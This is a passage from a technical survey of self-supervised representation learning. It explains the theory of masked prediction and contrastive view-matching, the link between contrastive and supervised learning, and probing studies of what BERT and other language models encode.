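Larger values mean a lower loss. The only structural difference is the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which contains each coordinate's variance. The model can use a visible coordinate to help reconstruct that coordinate, but it has to predict a hidden one from the others.

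A room has two working thermometers and a third that is broken and gives random readings. The working ones have variance 2 each and covariance 1, and the broken one has variance 10 and no correlation with either. An autoencoder that sees all three readings but can store only one number does best by storing the broken thermometer's reading, because that removes the most error (10, against 3 for the best combination of the other two). With masking, the broken thermometer contributes nothing, since no other reading predicts it. The best number to store is then the sum of the two working readings, which tracks the room's temperature.

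Medina Moreira and colleagues proved a general version. When the noise is sufficiently uneven, a linear masked autoencoder recovers the hidden factor from a number of examples proportional to $d$, the number of coordinates. The unmasked version, which is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), fails at any fixed ratio of examples to coordinates. When the noise is equally strong everywhere, masking has no such advantage, and the two methods are predicted to need the same number of examples.

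In the later classification test, the label is the sign of the hidden factor, so whatever the coordinates share is useful by design. Real data don't guarantee this. The parts of a photograph share lighting as well as a subject, and nothing in masked prediction favors capturing the subject over the lighting.

Their other result concerns how often to change the mask. If each example comes with $K$ fixed masks that training reuses, and the hidden factor is weak, the number of examples needed is proportional to

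$$1+\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)}-1\right).$$

When half the coordinates are hidden, using a single fixed mask doubles the amount of data needed compared with using a fresh mask each time. At a masking rate of 15%, a single fixed mask multiplies the amount by 3.9, while ten masks reduce that factor to about 1.3. Each new mask gives the learner a new prediction problem about the same example, so it learns more from the same data.

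Experiments on real data are consistent with this. In image models trained without random cropping or flipping, fresh masks gave more accurate representations than fixed ones. Adding cropping and flipping narrowed the gap, mainly by helping the fixed masks, since a new crop puts different content under the same mask. In a medium-sized BERT, the average score on eight language tasks was 62.7 with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten, and 66.4 with a fresh mask each time. An earlier, widely cited comparison from the RoBERTa project found only modest gains from fresh masks, but its baseline already used ten masks per text.

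## What theory says matching views keeps and discards

Masked prediction trains a model to represent whatever in the visible part helps predict the hidden part. Matching views instead trains an encoder to give two altered copies of a picture similar representations, which rewards it for representing what the alterations leave unchanged and penalizes it for representing what they change. A second term in the loss, or some other safeguard against collapse, spreads the representations of different pictures apart.

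### Agreement and spread

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, called these two pressures alignment and uniformity. Alignment is the closeness of two views of the same example. Uniformity is how evenly the representations cover the surface of a sphere, where they all lie because contrastive methods rescale every vector to length 1. As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the InfoNCE loss minus $\ln M$ approaches

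$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}\right],$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are views of one example and $x^-$ is drawn at random. The first term is lowest when both views always get the same vector, and the second when the vectors cover the sphere evenly. A collapsed encoder scores $-1/\tau$ on the first and $+1/\tau$ on the second, which cancel. At a temperature of 0.5, perfect alignment and an even spread in 128 dimensions would give about −1.98. With a finite set of pictures no encoder can have both exactly, because perfect alignment leaves only one point per picture.

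Wang and Isola trained encoders only on measures of alignment and uniformity, and these performed as well as, or better than, encoders trained with the contrastive loss. An older explanation is that contrastive learning maximises the mutual information between views. This fits the evidence less well, since tighter bounds on mutual information have often produced worse representations.

But alignment and uniformity don't explain why pictures of dogs end up close together. If the views of different pictures never resembled each other, a flexible enough encoder could scatter the pictures over the sphere at random, keeping only each picture's views together, and its loss would be as low as if it had grouped the dogs.

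### Chains of overlapping views

Overlap between the views of different pictures brings the dogs together. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, gave the example of two very different French bulldogs. Their photographs may have no view in common, but a chain of other bulldog photographs can connect them, each close to the next. The photographs in the chain need not be in the training set, as long as they could occur.

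HaoChen and colleagues turned this into a graph. Every possible altered picture is a point, and the weight of the edge between two points is the probability that both arise as views of one natural picture. They then proposed a variant of the contrastive loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right],$$

and proved that minimising it recovers, up to a linear transformation, the leading eigenvectors of the normalised table of edge weights. Computing those eigenvectors is the core of spectral clustering, a classical method for dividing a graph into tightly connected groups.

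They prove that a linear classifier on these representations makes few errors if few edges run between different classes and the representation has more dimensions than the graph has separate clusters. The classes can be coarser than the clusters, so a graph that separates breeds can still support the label "dog". But there must be few edges between the particular classes being distinguished. This is plausible for dogs and cats under ordinary cropping and recolouring, but it fails for red and green apples if the augmentation shifts hues, because one photograph can then easily produce both a red apple and a green one.

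### Shape and colour

To illustrate the mechanism, suppose each picture shows a square or a circle, in red or blue, with the four combinations equally common. A view keeps the picture's shape with probability 0.9 and its colour with probability 0.5. If an attribute isn't kept, its value is chosen again at random, with both options equally likely. Let $s$ be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for blue.

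The *stability* of an attribute is the average product of its values in two views of the same picture. With probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, both views keep the original shape and the product is 1. Otherwise, at least one view redraws the shape and the product averages zero, so shape has a stability of 0.81. Colour has a stability of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The product $sc$, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two kinds, has a stability of $0.81 \times 0.25 \approx 0.20$.

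The graph has four points. The edge between a red square and a blue square has weight 0.085, and the edge between a red square and a red circle has weight 0.015. Squares of different colours are connected almost six times as strongly as a square and a circle of the same colour.

Suppose the encoder can output only one number per picture. To prevent collapse, we require that number to have mean 0 and variance 1. Every such function of the four pictures has the form $f = a\,s + b\,c + d\,sc$ with $a^2+b^2+d^2=1$, and its average agreement across two views is

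$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X^{(1)})f(X^{(2)})\right] = 0.81\,a^2 + 0.25\,b^2 + 0.20\,d^2.$$

The best choice is $a = \pm 1$ and $b = d = 0$. The encoder then outputs the shape and nothing about the colour, though every view has a colour. It discards colour because the colour of one view poorly predicts the colour of the other. If the augmentation kept colour with probability 0.9 and shape with probability 0.5, the same training on the same pictures would keep colour and discard shape. With the original settings, a second output would encode colour and a third would encode the combination.

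### The two-view operator

The general version of this calculation appeared in September 2026. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, asked which later tasks a representation can still support if training used only pairs of views. They assume that an original picture gives rise to two views, drawn independently by the same random procedure. The two-view operator $T$ turns any function $f$ of a picture into another function:

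$$(Tf)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X^{(2)}) \mid X^{(1)} = x\right].$$

This is the expected value of $f$ in the second view, given the first. In the example, $Ts = 0.81\,s$, so if one view shows a square, the expected shape code of the other is 0.81. The functions that $T$ only rescales are its modes, $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$. Their scale factors, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, are called stabilities and lie between 0 and 1. For the four pictures, $T$ is the table of edge weights multiplied by four, so its modes are the eigenvectors from the graph.

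The training objective in the theory is to maximise the agreement between views,

$$\max_F\ \sum_{i=1}^{r}\mathbb{E}\left[F_i(X^{(1)})\,F_i(X^{(2)})\right],$$

for a representation $F$ with $r$ coordinates $F_1, \dots, F_r$. Every coordinate must have mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates may be correlated. This requirement, called whitening, rules out collapse. Luthra and colleagues proved that the best $F$ contains exactly the $r$ most stable modes, possibly rotated, as long as there is a gap between $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_{r+1}$. No label appears anywhere in the objective or its solution.

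Labels enter only when someone asks what the finished representation is good for. Take a yes-or-no property $Y = \pm 1$ of the original picture, with both values equally common. Let $\eta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, which is everything a single view reveals about $Y$. The *captured posterior energy* is the part of $\eta$ that lies within the selected modes:

$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j^2, \qquad \beta_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(X)\,\psi_j(X)\right].$$

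$B$ runs from 0, when the representation has lost the property, to 1, when a linear readout recovers it perfectly. In the example, a view that shows a square came from a square with probability 0.95, so $\eta = 0.9\,s$ for shape, and the one-dimensional representation has $B = 0.81$. For colour, $B$ is 0 with one dimension and 0.25 with two. The most that any representation of a single view can reach for colour is 0.25, so the two-dimensional representation loses nothing further. On unaltered pictures, the one-dimensional encoder would identify the shape every time but contain no information about colour.

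As with a linear probe, a low $B$ does not always mean that the representation lacks the information. With two dimensions, the representation contains both shape and colour, but $B$ is 0 for the property "red square or blue circle". This is because the property is the product of $s$ and $c$, and no weighted sum of them equals that product, although a deeper probe could compute it.

### From stability to a handful of labels

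$B$ also determines how tightly the two classes cluster in the direction that separates them. Whitening fixes the total variance in every direction at 1. In the direction that joins the two class averages, the difference between those averages accounts for $B$ of that variance, which leaves $1-B$ within each class on average. The squared distance between the averages is $4B$. Adding up the two within-class variances and dividing by that squared distance gives

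$$\tilde V = \frac{2(1-B)}{4B} = \frac{1-B}{2B}.$$

In the one-dimensional representation, $\tilde V$ for shape is $0.19/1.62 \approx 0.12$. In the two-dimensional representation, $\tilde V$ for colour is $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$, so the two colours overlap heavily.

The corresponding ratio for the spread in all directions together is $(r-B)/(2B)$. With 100 dimensions and $B = 1$, it is still 49.5. A class can therefore be easy to pick out without forming a tight cluster, because it is narrow in the one direction that matters for the label and broad in the others, which hold information about everything else the views share.

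A nearest-centroid classifier is a simple way to use a few labels. It averages the representations of $m$ labelled examples from each class and assigns a new picture to the class with the closer average. Luthra and colleagues proved that its expected error is at most

$$1-B \;+\; \frac{r-B}{m} \;+\; \frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}.$$

The term $1-B$ measures what the representation fails to capture, and adding labels does not reduce it. The other terms come from estimating the averages from few examples, and they shrink as $m$ grows. Adding dimensions can raise $B$, but it also raises $r/m$, so the best representation size depends on the number of labels.

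For shape, with one dimension and five labelled examples per class, the bound is $0.19 + 0.038 + 0.023 \approx 0.25$. With many examples it falls to 0.19. The true error would then be 0.05, because one view in twenty shows the wrong shape, so the bound holds but is loose.

A representation can keep several properties at once. If two properties are unrelated and the representation captures both well, the directions that separate their classes are nearly at right angles. The averages of the combined classes are then near the corners of a box whose sides are proportional to $\sqrt{B}$. In the two-dimensional example, the averages for the four kinds of original picture are exactly $(\pm 0.9, \pm 0.5)$, which form a rectangle that is longer in the direction of shape.

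### Forty attributes of faces

Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA, a collection of about 203,000 face photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. They trained one encoder with VICReg and another with W-MSE, a method that enforces whitening, and also examined three encoders that others had trained on ImageNet. None of the five encoders was trained with the CelebA labels.

Some attributes survived much better than others. The most recoverable came close to $B = 1$ with a moderate number of dimensions, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. The trained encoders captured more than an untrained network did over a broad range of sizes.

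Luthra and colleagues measured $B$ on one set of photographs and the spread on another, and the relation $\tilde V = (1-B)/(2B)$ held closely across more than two orders of magnitude. Because the relation is an algebraic identity for any whitened representation, however it was produced, the agreement mainly shows that the estimates carry over to new photographs.

A more informative test compared two ways of obtaining $B$. One measured it directly from the full representation. The other ranked directions in the representation, without labels, by their stability across pairs of views, kept the stable ones, and computed how much of each attribute they contained. For VICReg trained on CelebA, the method kept 2,046 of 2,048 directions, so agreement was almost guaranteed. For the ImageNet encoders, it kept between 263 and 806, and the median discrepancy between the two results was still below 0.05.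 Information about the attributes is therefore mostly in the directions that are stable across views. But the test considered only directions within a trained encoder, so it does not show that training had found the most stable functions possible.

The error bound is tighter than earlier ones. For telling male from female faces with the W-MSE encoder, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 0.490 with one labelled example per class, 0.223 with ten and 0.161 with 500. Three earlier bounds of the same type never fell below 2 for this attribute, which makes them uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

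The main theory assumes exact whitening, unlimited data, perfect optimisation and evenly split yes-or-no labels. Luthra and colleagues extended parts of it. Barlow Twins and VICReg use a penalty that only encourages whitening, and an idealised version of them selects the same modes but stretches the more stable ones. An idealised version of methods that predict one view's representation from the other's, such as SimSiam and JEPA, also selects the same modes, but it leaves out stop-gradient and moving averages. Their solutions do not cover SimCLR's own loss.

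### Augmentations as changes of style

The CelebA experiments kept the augmentations fixed. In an earlier paper, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) varied them and recorded which information the representation lost. Under their stricter idealisation, a picture $x = f(c, s)$ comes from two blocks of latent variables, content $c$, which an augmentation never changes, and style $s$, which it may change. (Here $c$ and $s$ no longer stand for colour and shape.) A view is $\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$, where $\tilde s$ is the style after augmentation.

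In causal terms, content may influence style, as when an animal's species affects its colour, but style does not influence content. An augmentation then acts as an intervention on style, producing the picture that would have resulted if the style had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Content and style do not need to be statistically independent, although earlier theories of this kind usually required independence of their latent variables.

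Their result closest to practice concerns an encoder $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2\right] - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. This is alignment plus uniformity again, and InfoNCE approaches it as the number of negatives grows. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that the minimiser contains all the information about content and none about style beyond what content itself implies. More exactly, $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The individual content variables may come out thoroughly mixed together.

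The proof has three steps. First, an encoder that uses only content can reach the minimum, because its output is the same across views and can be made uniform, the distribution with the highest entropy. Every other minimiser must therefore give the same output across views and have uniformly distributed outputs. Second, a minimiser's output cannot depend on style anywhere, because some change of style would then make the output differ between views. Third, an output that is a smooth function of content and uniformly distributed must retain all of the content.

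In terms of the two-view operator, every function of content has a stability of exactly 1, and any function that depends on a style variable the augmentation changes has a lower stability. The 2026 theory extends this to attributes that augmentations sometimes change.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The function that turns latent variables into pictures is smooth and invertible, so no two settings look alike.
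- The latent variables are continuous and can take any combination of values.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and can move freely in a neighbourhood of its old value.
- The encoder's output has exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables.
- Training reaches the global minimum with unlimited data.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that an output with too few dimensions encoded a mixture of only some of the content, while one with too many also encoded style in its spare capacity, because doing so raised the entropy.

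They first tested the theory on simulated data with five content and five style variables. A regression from the representation explained between 98% and 100% of the variation in content in every setting. It explained 7% of the variation in style when the variables were independent and every style variable changed. This rose to 80% when content influenced style, as expected if the regression can infer style from content.

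They then rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, with known positions, rotations and lighting, and trained encoders on these images with different augmentations. The table gives scores for predicting three properties from the encoders' outputs, where 1 is perfect.

| How the two views differ | Object class | Background hue | Spotlight position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
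| Colour distortion only | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Small crops only | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Scene rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

With crops alone, the encoder learned the background hue perfectly, but its output predicted the object class no better than guessing among seven classes. The encoder was matching crops by colour, a shortcut that SimCLR's colour distortion blocks. Adding that distortion, with the same pictures and network, made the class perfectly readable.

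Two results fit the theory less neatly. Colour distortion alone does not change an object's class, so class counts as content, yet the score for class was only 0.42. It was 1.00 when the researchers instead changed the hues in the scene description and rendered the picture again. Distorting the pixels produces colours that no scene in the collection could have, and the encoder could match views by those extra regularities. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also describe class as the only content left after cropping and colour distortion, but the position of the spotlight survived almost as well. The renderer chose that position independently of class, and matching views preserved it because the augmentation didn't disturb it.

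### Is contrastive learning supervised learning in disguise?

If contrastive learning ends up separating the classes that people use, it may be a form of supervised learning, and this objection has a mathematical basis. In *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, Lee (2025) starts with a supervised loss that pulls each image towards the average representation of its class and pushes it away from the nearest average of another class. Computing a class average requires labels, so Lee replaces it with the average over the image's own views. After some approximations, the resulting loss closely resembles InfoNCE.

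The derivation assumes that classes are equally common and that augmentations never change an image's class. The substitute is better when the views of one dog resemble dogs in general. When Lee added or removed augmentations in SimCLR, accuracy tended to be higher where the two averages were closer. So the link to human classes depends on the augmentations, which people choose.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved a more direct connection. They compared the ordinary contrastive loss with a variant that uses labels for one purpose only: it removes images of the same class from the negatives. The variant still doesn't pull images of one class together. It only stops pushing them apart. Both losses leave the positive pair out of the denominator, a small departure from SimCLR. For $C$ classes of equal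 size, and for any encoder whatever,

$$0 \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{negatives-only}} \;\le\; \ln\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right).$$

The bound is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.072 for 100 and 0.0074 for 1,000. It shrinks because same-class negatives become rarer. With 1,000 classes, they make up only about one negative in a thousand, so removing them hardly changes the sum. The factor $e^2$ covers the worst case, in which the same-class negatives have a cosine of 1 and all the others have a cosine of −1. These figures assume a temperature of 1. At other temperatures the same argument gives a factor of $e^{2/\tau}$, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the bound for 1,000 classes is about 13, too large to be useful.

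The inequality holds for every labelling with classes of that size, including meaningless ones. If a lottery divided a million photographs into 1,000 equal groups, the contrastive loss would still be within 0.0074 of the "supervised" loss for those groups. The theorem therefore shows that this particular supervised loss depends very little on its labels when there are many classes, and a small gap is not evidence that the model had access to labels.

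Two losses with similar values can also have different solutions. Luthra, Yang and Galanti showed that if an encoder can place each image anywhere, the one that minimizes the negatives-only loss maps all images of a class to a single point. An encoder trained without labels can't be expected to do this, because its loss does not distinguish the real classes from other groupings of the same size. Training with labels gave better results in their experiments. With 100 labelled examples per class, a linear probe on mini-ImageNet reached 81.3% after negatives-only training, compared with 72.9% after contrastive training.

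In a follow-up, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) compared the representations themselves. They trained pairs of networks from the same starting point, with the same batches and augmentations. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two networks have the same pattern of similarities between images and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, the contrastive network had a CKA of 0.87 with the negatives-only network and 0.043 with a network trained on the standard supervised contrastive loss, which does pull images of the same class together.

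Much of the objection no longer holds given those two numbers. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so in a batch of 1,024 images only about five others share a given image's class. The negatives-only loss differs from the contrastive loss in how it treats those five. A label-free network resembles a supervised one that barely uses its labels, but not the one that uses them fully.

The similarity rose with the number of classes and with the temperature, as the theory predicts, but fell when training went on much longer. The weights of the two networks grew far apart while their representations stayed similar. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti also proved a lower bound on the CKA, but it can become too loose to guarantee any similarity after the first few passes of large-scale training, so the evidence for similar representations is mostly experimental.

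The contrastive networks in these studies had no access to human labels, which were used only for the comparison networks and the probes. In Luthra, Yang and Galanti's experiments, contrastive training cut the spread within classes by about a factor of ten along the line between class averages, but reduced the total spread only modestly. Negatives-only training, which uses labels, substantially reduced both. The contrastive network made the classes easy to separate but kept much of the variation within them, including variation in other features its views shared.

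## Probing studies of language models

The theory of masked prediction identifies distinctions that a model has to represent, but not how a deep network such as BERT arranges them. Researchers study this arrangement with probes, which are small classifiers and regressions that predict a property from a frozen model's internal representations. Most of this work concerns grammar and word meaning, because linguists and psychologists had already labelled large collections of text and words for both.

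### How a probing study works

1. The researchers take a pretrained model and freeze it, so that its parameters can't change.
2. They run labelled sentences through it and store the vector for each word of interest at every layer. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, has an input layer and 12 further layers, so each word yields 13 vectors.
3. For each layer, they train a separate probe to predict the label from the vector.
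4. They test each probe on examples that they kept out of its training.

People supplied the labels in step 3, but only the probe learns from them, after pretraining has finished. The labels name distinctions the encoder may already make. For example, BERT may place nouns and verbs in different regions, and the probe learns which region linguists call "noun".

A linear probe can be simple enough to compute in one step. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, stack the word vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, write the labels as zeros and ones in a matrix $Y$, and calculate

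$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. For a new word with vector $x$, the predicted label is the one with the largest entry in $xW$. They also train a non-linear probe with a hidden layer of 64 units.

"Held-out examples" can mean new occurrences of familiar words or words absent from the probe's training data. A probe tested on new sentences has usually seen most of their words in training and can score well by recognising them. Testing on absent words rules this out.

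### Syntax trees as distances

One of the founding results concerned the syntax of whole sentences. Linguists describe syntax with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dogs near the gate bark", "bark" is one link from "dogs", although three words separate them. "Gate" is next to "bark" but three links away, through "near" and "dogs". To predict "bark" rather than "barks", a model has to match the verb to the plural "dogs", not the singular "gate".

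Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix $B$ that turns distances between word vectors into distances in the tree:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j.$$

They trained only $B$, on newspaper sentences that linguists had parsed, and used the same $B$ for every sentence. They used squared distances because these worked better in practice, and Pythagoras' theorem may explain why. If every link in a tree has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, two words that are three links apart have a squared distance of $1+1+1=3$.

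Hewitt and Manning turned the distances back into a tree by joining the words of each test sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total distance. They then counted how many of the true links this recovered. They also tested whether a similar probe, which estimates a word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector, could identify the root, usually the main verb.

| Representation | Links recovered | Root found |
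| --- | --- | --- |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after an untrained network | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, learned to predict words from left to right and from right to left. The untrained network in the table has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but random weights. It beat the simple chain of neighbours by 11 points, since even a random network mixes information from nearby words. Comparing ELMo with this baseline shows that training accounts for 17 of the 28 points by which ELMo beat the chain.

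The syntactic information was also compact. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but allowing $B$ more than 64 or 128 did not improve the results further.

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* argues that work of this kind conflates syntax with semantics. In the example, dogs bark and gates don't, so vectors that recorded only which meanings go together would also place "dogs" near "bark". The untrained baseline can't distinguish the two, because pretraining could have improved either kind of knowledge. The structural probe shows that most of the tree can be recovered from the geometry, but not that BERT represents grammar separately from meaning.

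### From parts of speech to coreference

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which uses one probe design for many kinds of linguistic label. The probe receives only the vectors from one or two marked stretches of a sentence. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", it might receive the vectors for "Disney" and "it" and have to decide whether they refer to the same thing. It never receives the other words, so any information it uses about them must come from those vectors.

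Tenney and colleagues scored the probe with F1, which combines the share of its predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that it finds. The probe averaged 87.3 with BERT-large and 75.2 with only BERT-large's input vectors, which contain no information about the surrounding words. Context helped most with tasks that depend on the rest of the sentence. The score rose from 69.0 to 87.0 for classifying phrases and from 75.7 to 91.4 for coreference, the task in the Disney example. The score for recognising types of names rose only from 91.8 to 96.5, because the type is often clear from the name itself. For one set of finer semantic properties, such as whether a participant is aware of an event, it rose by 2.5 points.

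Three further tests on ELMo show where such gains come from. With random weights above the word vectors, the model still improved somewhat on the word-only baseline, but the learned weights accounted for more than 70% of ELMo's full gain. Adding one neighbouring word on each side to the word-only probe's input closed 72% of the gap to the full model, so much of the useful context was local. On a task where the probe identifies the relation between two things, such as cause and effect, an unordered list of the sentence's words supplied more than 70% of ELMo's advantage, since a word like "caused" often indicates the relation.

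Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, then used edge probing to locate information within BERT. They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured the gain from adding layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}).$$

They also let a single probe combine all the layers and recorded how much weight it gave to each. Both measures produced the same broad order: parts of speech became available first, then phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. This order resembles the sequence of steps that engineers designed by hand for older language-processing software.

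The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. After probes on later layers identified "toronto" as the object of "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team.

The two measures gave different depths. In BERT-large, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the combined probe put most of its weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but with information more spread out than the best-scoring layer suggests. Claims about which properties become readable in earlier layers are therefore safer than claims that a particular layer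 contains a property.

### When the probe learns the task

A probe trained on thousands of labelled words can learn a lot by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" whenever it receives the vector for "walk". This output is correct, but the probe produces it without using the word's role in the sentence.

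In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure the problem. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

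| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, a probe of that size did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real syntax (92.3%).

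Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but had lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier for a probe to extract from that layer.

This criticism applies to edge probing, because its probe also has a hidden layer. Its absolute scores are therefore weak evidence. The gain over the word-only baseline is stronger evidence, because a probe that only memorised words could also do so from the word-only vectors.

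Low selectivity on a control task can mean that the probe is too powerful, or that the vectors make word identity very easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By the usual standard this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. A random tag still depends on the word, and the representation contains information about the word.

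Researchers still rely on the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the check on high probe accuracy. Some researchers now design the control to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), transplanting early states from a chain of reasoning into another run succeeded more often than transplanting late ones, so the probes might have been relying on a state's position in the chain. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position could not explain their success.

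### Inflection and word identity

Li and Subramani tested whether findings about BERT and ELMo hold for newer models. They probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B, using text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They tested 19 models on English and fewer on each of the other languages. For every word, one probe predicted the inflection, such as plural or past tense, and another predicted the lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form. "Walked" has the same lexeme as "walk" and the same inflection as "jumped".

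The table gives results for the linear probe on English at the input layer, halfway through the network and at the final layer.

| Model and property | Accuracy | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, inflection | 0.93, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.35, 0.56, 0.61 |
| BERT-base, lexeme | 0.86, 0.67, 0.51 | 0.09, 0.13, 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inflection | 0.91, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.04, 0.48, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lexeme | 0.86, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.00, 0.15, 0.12 |

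Probes could predict inflection at every layer. In five of the six languages, their accuracy was above 0.9 at most layers, and in Turkish it was between about 0.8 and 0.9. Selectivity was typically between 0.4 and 0.6 after the first layers.

Selectivity rises with depth mainly because accuracy on the control task falls. For inflection in BERT-base, subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a control accuracy of 0.59 at the input and 0.34 at the final layer. The vectors lose some of the information that distinguishes individual word forms but keep the information that marks them as plural or past tense. This is evidence of abstraction that the accuracy column alone would not reveal, because accuracy hardly changes.

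Lexeme accuracy was high in the early layers, but Li and Subramani describe its selectivity as close to zero. In the English results for single models, it reached about 0.18. They conclude that surface correlations account for most of the early accuracy. But one would expect a small difference between lexeme and random-tag accuracy even from a model that represents words perfectly well. The lexeme and the random tag both depend almost entirely on the word form, so a probe can do well on both by recognising forms. It does better on lexemes only if related forms such as "walk" and "walked" have something in common that it can use.

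The fall in lexeme accuracy with depth, which was steepest in Turkish (from 0.95 to 0.25), is also hard to interpret. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep less information about the identity of individual words as they take in context, but they point out that the lexeme task has far more possible answers than the inflection task and that rare words cause most of the errors. The difficulty of the lexeme task could therefore explain part of the gap in accuracy between the two.

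Adding capacity to the probe rarely helped. The non-linear probes were slightly more accurate on lexemes but on average less selective, which agrees with Hewitt and Liang's results on ELMo. The exception was Turkish, where the non-linear probe was more selective for several models.

Li and Subramani also probed saved copies of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B from different points in their pretraining. Inflection was already highly readable in the earliest copies, while lexeme accuracy tended to fall as training went on. They also compared some models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, a step that uses human-written or human-selected answers. In the final layer of Pythia 6.9B, accuracy went from 0.953 before fine-tuning to 0.954 after it for inflection, and from 0.772 to 0.789 for lexemes, so next-word prediction had already made both properties about as readable as they were after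 fine-tuning.

### Fifty-eight properties of word meaning

Grammar might be an easy case, because word endings and word order give direct clues to it. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) studied 58 features of words, most of which psychologists measure by asking people or timing their responses. These include how pleasant a word is, how concrete it is, how strongly people associate it with smell or hand movements, and at what age they learned it. The other 16 features, which measure word frequency and the variety of contexts a word appears in, come from text collections.

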